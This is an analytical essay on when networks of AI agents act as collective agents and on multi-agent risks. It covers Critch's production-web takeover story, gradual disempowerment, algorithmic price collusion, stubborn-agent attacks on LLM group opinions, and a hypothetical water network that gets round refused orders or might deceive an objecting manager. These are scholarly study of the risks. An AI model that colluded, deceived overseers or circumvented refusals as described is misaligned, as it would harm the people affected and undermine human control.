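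The last step is to model several agents as one. The modeller groups several decisions in the detailed game into a single decision in a simpler game, and specifies how changes in the first correspond to changes in the second. Suppose the price of electricity doubles. The modeller can let all five systems respond and then summarise the result, or put the higher price into the simpler game and let its single agent respond. If both methods give the same predictions for every change the correspondence covers, and when nothing changes, the simpler game is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The five systems then count as a collective agent if the single agent in the simpler game meets the definition.

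A network can lack a goal of its own even when its members all want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. For example, the utility's forecasting and scheduling systems could each choose between an old data format (0) and a new one (1). If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. The pair therefore does not form a single agent, because one agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format.

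It would form one if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that different standards of rationality may matter for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves, and leave this for later work. Copies that expect each other to reason alike might coordinate more easily than unrelated agents, so a network built on one model could be more likely to pass the test than a network of varied specialists.

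### How a whole can pursue what no part pursues

A common design in reinforcement learning, called actor-critic, has two parts. The actor chooses an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the state affects a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, while the critic's payoff depends only on how accurate the prediction is:

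actor's payoff = predicted reward

critic's payoff = −(actual reward − predicted reward)²

Neither part has the actual reward as its payoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor decides whether to fill a reservoir at night or by day, and that the reward is 1 if water pressure holds the next day and 0 otherwise. Filling at night leaves the reservoir full 90% of the time, and filling by day 60%. Pressure holds with probability 0.8 if the reservoir is full and 0.3 if it is not. An accurate critic predicts

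night: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

day: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The actor chooses the night. If engineers then install better pumps, so that filling by day leaves the reservoir full 95% of the time, the prediction for the day rises to 0.775 and the actor switches to the day. A single agent that cared only about water pressure would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in the simple version with two actions and two states, the model with one reward-maximising agent is always a valid abstraction of the model with two parts.

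Their proof explains something that had puzzled earlier researchers. When a standard method for finding incentives is applied to such diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence the state, but the system as a whole clearly does. An inspector who examined the two separately would find that one makes predictions and the other seeks high predictions, and might conclude that nothing in the system has an incentive to affect whether the reservoir is full.

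This is an important counterexample to the doubt about specialised systems, because it shows that a network can have a goal that none of its members has. But the proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly, even for the action the actor doesn't take, and real critics make mistakes. Engineers also build actor-critic systems to maximise the reward, so they expect the whole system to have that goal. Hammond and colleagues worry more about goals that emerge unplanned from combinations of innocuous systems, and the actor-critic example doesn't show how often that happens.

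### Ruling out a collective agent, and measuring one

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the reassuring direction. Suppose that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. A decision in the simple model cannot then be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- Each member decision that makes it up has a fixed policy, which would stay the same however the rest of the world worked.
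- The simple model keeps all the distinctions in what the combined decision-maker observes.

The first condition matters most, because if no member would ever adapt its policy, the group cannot adapt either. The second rules out apparent changes of policy that are only reactions to something the simple model leaves out. Suppose that a pump always runs when electricity is cheap and the tank is low, but the simple model records only the price. In a wet year the tank is seldom low, so the pump seems to have changed its policy, although it has only reacted to the tank's level.

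Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could give some assurance about AI systems set up to argue against or oversee one another, like Drexler's proposed competing critics. If such systems came to act as one agent, the checks would fail. The theorem would apply to a pipeline of simple fixed programs, but much less readily to language-model agents. An agent that reads about a closed road and plans another route is reacting to an observation, which a fixed policy allows. But developers also retrain their models and rewrite instructions when results are poor, and an agent may revise its whole approach after it learns how its surroundings work. Whether its policy counts as fixed depends on how much of this the modeller includes.

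When a group does adapt, the same framework can measure how well it fits the model of a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution by their own country and suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the pollution levels at which no voter could do better by voting differently. They then trained a simpler model, in which each country is one agent with its own utility function, and tested it on 500 new changes to the citizens' preferences.

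The countries used one of three voting methods. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly. The second method takes the median vote, and the third picks one citizen at random as dictator. The table compares the model's average error, summed over the five countries, with the error of a baseline that always predicts no change.

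| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The model was in a sense guaranteed to do well under VCG, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of exactly the form the model assumes for a country. Its success under the median vote is more informative because it had no such guarantee there. Under a random dictator, the country pursues one citizen's preferences in one round and another's in the next, and treating it as a single agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change. Part of that error comes from the random draw, which no model could predict.

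The population was the same throughout, so the rule for combining votes determined whether a country behaved like one agent. This is consistent with the pumping station example. But the simulated citizens respond perfectly to one another, and the experiment involved no language-model agents. The framework describes behaviour once everyone has settled into a stable pattern, whereas agents that learn at the same time may cycle without ever settling. Jørgensen and colleagues offer their work as a foundation for studies of real networks.

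### Thermostats, fish, markets, companies and the water network

The test does not count a thermostat as a non-trivial agent, because its policy is fixed. A thermostat that switches the boiler on below 20 degrees would still do so if somebody rewired the boiler to cool the room. It does have a goal in the weaker sense defined at the start. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests another reason to put it low on the scale. A hungry animal seeks food in many different ways, and a description in terms of goals captures something those ways have in common that a purely mechanical description would miss, whereas a thermostat has only one way to warm a room. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat step by step, with eyes to spot shivering people and the ability to buy its own fuel, until it becomes hard to describe as anything but a system that wants a warm room.

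A school of fish is harder to classify. It turns away from a predator like a single animal, although it has no leader and presumably no fish thinks of the school as "we". We can reliably predict that the school will avoid the predator. If each fish only follows fixed rules about its neighbours, the theorem suggests that the school isn't a non-trivial agent over an afternoon. But over many generations, natural selection would change those rules if they stopped protecting fish, and a model that included selection might well give a different result. The same applies to a network of AI agents whose instructions stay fixed between monthly updates by their developers.

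The members of a collective agent may even have opposing aims, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Under textbook conditions of perfect competition, self-interested traders exchange the same quantity that a planner would choose to maximise their combined gains. If a drought raises the cost of supplying water, the market and the planner cut back by the same amount. So the market can pass the causal test, although nobody in it is trying to maximise the total. That total includes only the traders' gains and leaves out losses to, for example, a village that takes no part in the market. List would probably not accept such a market as an agent, since he thinks that when individuals merely coordinate their activity, only the individuals are agents. Real markets often depart from the textbook conditions, and this utility function then predicts their behaviour less well.

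A company usually has the strongest claim. It has procedures for forming judgements, it adapts when prices or laws change, and it can keep the same aims after all its original staff have left. List notes that deep disagreement among its members about those aims doesn't count against its agency, as long as outsiders still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does. A company whose rival factions take turns in charge would look more like the random dictator.

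Whether the water network counts as having a goal of its own depends on which goal one proposes. One hypothesis is that the network as a whole minimises cost, even in the original arrangement, where the five systems have separate measures. Suppose a leak wastes $40,000 of water a month and would take a crew a week to fix. In the same week, the crew could instead close ten small jobs that together save $2,000 a month. A single cost-minimising agent would fix the leak, but the repairs system sends the crew to the small jobs because it is judged on jobs closed per week. On this evidence, the five systems are not jointly minimising cost, even if purchasing and scheduling each do so in their own area.

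The later arrangement, in which an ordinary program starts new tasks every month, drew 5% more water each time. This growth was a by-product rather than a goal. If somebody closes the channel that carries surplus water to the farms, growth stops the next month and no system looks for another outlet. But the network does get round refused orders and broken pumps, so it steers reliably towards a supply 10% above the forecast.

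That is enough for a motive as defined at the start. If the village's source is the last one available, emptying it is a means of meeting the 10% reserve target. The managers who set that target would probably lower it if they heard about the dry wells, but the network would keep to it unless somebody had given it a reason to stop.

### Is a useful description a motive?

An electrician once helped Dennett protect his water pump by telling him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. Nobody concludes from this that lightning has a motive to destroy pumps, so a critic may say that talk of a network's goals is also just a convenient way of speaking.

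Lightning fails the causal test, as the critic wants, because the physical laws behind it stay fixed and it never adopts a new policy. A network that finds another supplier after a refusal does more than follow the easiest path, especially if it would change its methods when the old ones stopped working. List's stricter standard, which requires states that represent goals, is easier to apply to a network than to a brain because investigators can read the network's task list and messages. In the water network, they would find the 10% target written in the program. They would have more trouble finding a goal that existed only in the trained numbers of a language model.

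A more serious difficulty is that a network's past behaviour may not show what it would do in a new situation. Suppose that for three years the water network has behaved exactly as if it wanted a 10% reserve. The same record fits a network that wants the reserve unless a manager objects, and also one that would deceive a manager who objected. All three descriptions fit the past under the intentional stance, which gives no way to tell which will hold when a manager first objects. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe are about such new situations. The causal account does better because it also requires correct predictions about what happens when something is changed, but researchers can check only the changes they try or know how to model. To go further, they need evidence about how the agents work inside and what their training rewarded. So the critic is right that a good record of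 prediction does not establish how a network would behave in a crisis, whether the record is alarming or reassuring.

The villagers' wells are dry whichever description is right. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* remarks that a paranoid conspiracy theorist is at least right that it would be awful if everyone were out to get him and working together. The answer also affects what the villagers should do. The growth is only a by-product, so closing the farm channel ends it. The purchases will continue if one source of water is closed, because the network will look for another, so the villagers have to get the managers to change the target.

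Whether a group is an agent can also affect who is held to account. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. The sinking served none of the company's goals, but an inquiry found that the company was sloppy throughout. As List recounts, the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. He would hold the company itself responsible, in addition to any guilty individuals, and he tentatively extends the idea to some AI systems. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, holds that only groups that qualify as moral agents can bear responsibility, and that this is a more demanding standard than pursuing a goal. He therefore suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have built it to act as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

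## Harm that no member and no group aims at

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural harm to the categories of misuse and accidents. Structural harm comes from incentives and nobody aims at it, so there may be no agent who could have acted better. Without such an agent, it makes no sense to hold a company or a machine responsible.

Suppose that ten firms draw water from one underground source, and that each has an AI system that runs it for its owner. Drawing extra water brings a firm a gain of 3, say in millions of dollars a year. It also lowers the water table, which costs the ten firms 5 in total for deeper wells and more pumping, or 0.5 each. Each system compares the gain with its own firm's share of the cost:

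3 − 0.5 = 2.5

Drawing more is better by 2.5 whatever the other nine firms do, so a system that serves its owner will do it. When all ten do it, each firm gains 3 and bears ten shares of the cost:

3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2

Every system has served its owner, and every owner is worse off than if nobody had drawn the extra water.

Each firm has a motive to cause a small part of the damage, since it makes a net gain of 2.5 while costing the other nine a total of 4.5. But no firm has a motive to cause the total damage, which leaves it worse off too. The ten firms are also not a collective agent seeking the owners' profit, because a single agent in charge of all ten would compare the gain of 3 with the whole cost of 5 and leave the water in the ground.

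The firms could escape by agreement, even if some didn't join. If seven stop, each of them loses 1.5 instead of 2, even though the other three carry on. With only six members, each member would still lose 2. But when seven stop, the three outsiders gain 1.5 each, and any of the seven could gain by quietly breaking the deal while the others kept to it.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which a trap of this kind kills everyone and no single person or machine is the cause. He calls the pattern behind them a robust agent-agnostic process.

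His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one walker to drop out. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on the idea with Critch and posts as tkgilbert, explains that in such cases the roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, account for more of what happens than the choices of particular firms do.

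A process that recovers from disturbances seems to have a goal. Critch says one could define it as an agent, but he thinks this would confuse more than it would help. He looks instead for the control loop that keeps the process going.

In his main story, the "production web", the loop is competitive pressure. Rival technology companies sell software that can analyse a business and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including much of their staff management. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to almost every industry.

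The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a network that needs nothing from outside. One of them develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous payments.

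Each company now roughly maximises production in its industry, although its actual objectives are trained numbers that nobody can read. People receive a flood of cheap goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content, but it is hard to bring a legal case against firms that make consumers richer.

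Eventually everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until the last people die.

Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same, which is why he thinks aligning or shutting down one particular system or company may not be enough.

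### Would an aligned company do this?

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others objected that the systems in the story must be misaligned. They argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce at top speed, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure oxygen as to build factories, and would warn the board.

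Perhaps competition would punish a company that spent anything on people. The critics thought this effect was far too weak, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose that everybody else reinvests 99% of their income while one owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest, and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's has grown by a factor of

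10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

The owner's wealth relative to theirs has fallen by about 31%, in an economy thousands of times richer.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach a deal. Critch also pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. A system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will almost certainly make some wrong ones in a million, although few wrong decisions are fatal and owners can correct many of them.

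For Christiano, a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. So the disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch's chief executive is aligned if the word means following the board's latest instruction, but not if it means serving what the board would want if it understood the consequences.

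The story depends most on the premise that owners and governments fail to agree on a limit while they can still enforce one. Competition alone explains only a case like the ten firms, where everybody loses and has a reason to stop. For humanity to die out, the losses would have to continue long after the owners knew about them. One participant in the discussion noted that the leading powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, over much smaller matters than their own extinction, and that there are few enough of these powers to bargain. Critch was less confident, and estimated a chance of 10% or more that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century.

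The last stage also seems to require misalignment. Companies that use up the oxygen while their owners suffocate are not serving those owners in any ordinary sense, and in Critch's post they act on objectives that nobody can read. The objection therefore holds for the last stage but not for the earlier ones, in which aligned systems could leave all their owners poorer and less able to stop. Every stage also relies on a shakier assumption, that firms always adopt the most efficient option. One reviewer, who has every newcomer they mentor study Critch's post, finds this assumption unconvincing because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object.

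### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do now partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on people to work, think and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

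In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and wages have taken about 60% of national income for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work too. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, that income disappears. Firms that keep close human oversight fall behind. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more likely.

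The losses then spread from one part of society to another. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make them wealthier. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until they can't meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. It can happen without any AI system seeking power or coordinating with another.

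The main criticism concerns who ends up disempowered. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. For example, suppose that wages are 60% of an economy's output, and that AI triples the output while wages fall to zero. A 20% tax on the new output would replace all the lost wages, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. But people who no longer produce anything must persuade the state to levy the tax and give them the money.

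So the critic expects a few people to concentrate power among themselves, rather than all humans to lose it. If alignment is solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies can ask honest and extremely capable AI advisers what will happen to them, and it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they lost everything. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment works is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop a system that was starving the voters.

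One of the paper's authors has answered part of this in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve collective action problems like that of the ten firms. Suppose several neighbouring states in an arms race each send a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree to stop. They might also each try to be the first to commit to a position they couldn't retreat from, or the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated treaty because they feared a trap. The author isn't certain, and says the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. Other defenders point to climate change, where governments have had expert warnings for decades and have still done too little.

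The climate comparison supports the milder outcome better than the worse one. Climate damage is slow and uneven, and many of those who cause it expect to escape the worst. Leaders who faced their own certain ruin would have a much stronger reason to act. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also offers a version that the critic found more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading developers and hundreds of smaller firms sell AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't quite serve its users either. People who use it freely get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify using it that way, and come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. This version requires mild misalignment to last for years, even with millions of AI systems working on alignment.

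Two later works criticise this argument. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether present institutions serve people well enough for the argument's account of their decline to be accurate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds historically implausible. People respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He expects anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheavals of its own, possibly before the technology arrives.

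This makes a smooth decline less likely. Resistance might win protections for workers, but the conflict might also push governments to rely on AI even faster. Together, the criticisms leave a fairly strong case that most people could lose influence without anyone planning it, but a much weaker case that everyone could.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In their report on risks from groups of AI agents, Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between the agents would be desirable.

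| Failure | The agents' objectives | Example | Does it need a motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly so | Two driverless cars try to make way for an ambulance and block it | No, because the failure defeats what both cars are trying to do |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | The ten firms lower the water table | Each firm needs a goal that conflicts with the others', but none needs to want the total loss |
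| Collusion | Those of rivals who should compete | Sellers keep prices high | Each seller needs a goal that high prices serve |

All three failures need goals in the weak sense, because Hammond and colleagues define them by the agents' objectives. None needs malice or a group goal. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with mixed objectives that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The term covers war, but also a personal assistant booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would be fully booked and half empty. Assistants that moved their users' savings to the best interest rate every morning could cause a run on a bank.

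More capable AI may reduce miscoordination, since agents with the same objectives can communicate and have no reason to lie to one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that this does not apply to conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired result, so more capable agents may produce worse results.

Hammond and colleagues also include a historical case, the "flash crash" on American stock markets, as an example of how effects spread through a network and how systems that react to one another can become unstable. They do not list it under any of the three headings.

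### A crash and a price rise

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. According to a joint report by the two main US market regulators, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

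High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The high volume made the selling program sell faster. In a simplified calculation, suppose each contract it sells changes hands r times within the next minute and nobody else trades. Its sales are then multiplied by 0.09 × r from one minute to the next, so they grow whenever r is above 1/0.09, or about 11.

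No program in the loop had a crash as its goal, and a crash served none of their owners. But a British trader, Navinder Sarao, did have a motive and may have contributed. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Researchers dispute how much difference his orders made. Even on the prosecutors' account, he was trying to profit from small price movements, and the collapse was as large as it was because of how other traders' programs reacted.

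Collusion is a different case because the harm to customers is profitable for the sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run profit it expected from charging price a after seeing last round's prices s. After each round it adjusted one entry:

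new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate or gave them information about cartels.

The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. With two firms, they typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 in a cartel, it would earn 170 to 190 with these programs. With four firms, the share fell to 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. This looks like the punishment human cartels use to discourage cheating.

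The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, which raised doubts about whether this could happen in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for it at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that apparently adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Greater efficiency would probably have raised margins at stations without rivals too, so the pattern fits collusion better. But the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used the software, and they couldn't see how it worked.

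Economists also disagree about what the simulated programs had learned. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that such high prices may come from too little experimenting rather than from threats to retaliate against price cuts. A program that stops trying new prices too early may never discover that it could profit by undercutting its rival. If so, the cartel prices result from a flaw in the programs, and better programs might compete harder. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator who looks for retaliation might find none.

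### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Making each system more loyal to its owner would not have prevented the harm in the markets or among the ten firms. Bariach and Law use cases like these to argue that developers and governments should work on the conditions agents share as seriously as on the agents themselves. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. The ten return with a catch and the others with nothing, so fewer captains are likely to turn back next time.

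Reputation, fines and officials such as harbourmasters help keep people who show restraint from losing out to those who don't. AI agents have few equivalent safeguards. Bariach and Law call groups of agents "unruly swarms" when their interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately. Aligned agents may not form an aligned group, and Bariach and Law stress that any real setting will also contain agents with other values, or none. Similarly, if seven firms agree to leave water in the ground, three that don't join can still pump it out.

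Tomašev and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for such conditions. They want agents to trade in markets partly closed off from the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, under rules that make harmful behaviour expensive. One rule is a tax on side effects. For the ten firms, a charge of 4.5 for drawing extra water would equal the cost to the other nine:

3 − 0.5 − 4.5 = −2

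No firm would then draw more. Any charge above 2.5 would be enough, but if the designers underestimated the damage and charged 2, each firm would still gain 0.5 by drawing more. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes every search slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee the more its entries resemble those already there. They add that redundancy is sometimes useful, in which case the fee would discourage useful entries.

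Another rule would require agents to deposit a stake before they take on risky work, and to forfeit it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. The stake needed depends on the chance of detection. If audits catch one violation in ten, a firm that gains 2.5 by breaking the rule has a reason to comply only if it stands to lose more than 25. With better audits, a smaller stake is enough. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose tamper-proof logs, so that investigators can trace an outcome back through a chain of agents, and a permanent identity for each agent, tied to a legal owner. Without such an identity, an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name.

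For sudden failures they propose circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end the fall. A pause works well for a loop that depends on speed, but it would do little to stop the ten firms, which can lower the water table just as far at a slower pace.

Cooperation presents rule-makers with a dilemma, because agents that become better at necessary agreements, such as the ten firms agreeing to draw less, may also become better at harmful ones, such as petrol stations agreeing to charge more. Critch named antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, among the reasons his companies' boards fail to slow down together. But Gilbert, his collaborator, thinks that particular market failures are the most likely route to disaster, and that AI firms may therefore justify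 new grounds for enforcing antitrust law. Both could be right if regulators can distinguish deals that protect outsiders from deals that exploit them, but two AI systems may reach either kind without communicating.

Most of this is untested. Taxes, deposits and trading pauses have long been used on people and companies, but nobody has shown that they would restrain large numbers of highly capable agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that designers still need to build and evaluate several kinds of market, starting with narrow uses. They acknowledge that a fully closed market would be safe but of little use, that the volume of transactions could overwhelm human reviewers, and that somebody could manipulate the AI judges that decide whether an agent has done its work properly. The layers of defence they propose protect well only if each layer fails for different reasons, which is doubtful if the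 traders, judges and monitors all run on similar models.

The rules would apply only to the agents inside the market. In Critch's version with the strict and lax countries, companies move to where the rules are loosest. Kulveit and colleagues worry about changes in elections, wages and culture, which no trading platform governs. They suggest some ways to slow the process, but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

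## Experiments on groups of individually well-behaved agents

Rules for markets of AI agents matter most if agents that behave well alone can behave badly together. A fair way to test this is to give the same task to a single agent and to a group built on the same model, then compare the results. Several experiments published in 2026 come close to this design, but they use different standards to assess behaviour.

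*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such standards. In its example, AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake for a charity, two governments and a logistics company. The agents are aligned in their objectives if they all work to deliver the aid, and aligned with human values if they protect life and distribute the aid without bias. They are aligned with preferences if each does what its own client wants, which for a government may mean serving its own citizens first. A group can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

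The experiments are also relevant to different cells of the water utility grid. Its rows were malice, a goal that conflicts with people's interests, and any goal at all. Its columns were a single system, the systems as a whole, and the people in charge.

### When a group settles on what its members would not choose

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agent received no arguments and had no memory of its earlier answers. The researchers tested nine language models, with every agent in a group running on the same model, and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights,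 and a few were trivial, such as cats and dogs.

An agent counts as aligned in this study if it follows its model's own default leaning, whether or not that leaning is a good one. Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent picks A is then close to

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

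Support for A grows whenever an agent's chance of picking A exceeds A's current share of the group. The table shows this for β = 2 and two invented leanings.

| Current share for A | Chance of picking A, weak leaning (h = 0.1) | Chance of picking A, strong leaning (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 69% |
| 20% | 12% | 31% |
| 10% | 6% | 17% |

With the weak leaning, 40% is a tipping point. If A starts below it, A tends to lose further support until about 48 of the 50 agents back B, although any of them would probably choose A if the group were evenly split. With the strong leaning, support for A recovers from any starting point. In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against only if β is greater than 1 and

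|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the right-hand side is about 0.27, which lies between the two leanings in the table.

Real models showed both patterns. When 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards self-identification. When 15 agents started on that side, some runs ended with each opinion, and when five did, virtually every run ended with biological sex classification. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy. By the formula, more than 60% of the pairs could trap a group of Gemma agents, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked this with 20 random pairs per model, starting with 95% of the agents on the "wrong" side, and the formula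 correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would recover.

But the researchers themselves created the majority that trapped these groups. When the agents started evenly split, they didn't turn against their own leaning, so it matters where a contrary majority would come from in practice. One possible source is an attacker. In another test on the gender pair, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, and the other 50 kept the new opinion after the 35 were removed. For some pairs, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough. In such an attack, whoever sends the stubborn agents has the motive, which belongs in the right-hand column of the grid, and the ordinary agents need none. If a contrary majority arose by chance, the result would at most bear on the bottom cell of the middle column, since the group returns to its consensus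 after small disturbances.

The bare prompt may also exaggerate conformity, because the agents had almost no information except the list of names and opinions. The researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. They tried five wordings of the prompt and found the same S-shaped curve each time, though changing the wording could move a particular pair into or out of the trap.

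Groups can also reverse their members' individual leaning without anyone imposing a majority from outside. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a naming game played by two agents at a time. Each agent chooses one of two words, and both gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. Each remembers its last five rounds. The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words. To study large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

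Interaction between agents sometimes strengthened a preference, sometimes created one where single agents had none, and sometimes reversed one. Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but in groups of 24, two models settled on "her" and the other two on "his". Given "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", while groups of six or more tended towards "gay". So testing one agent, or even a group of four, could give the wrong prediction for a larger group.

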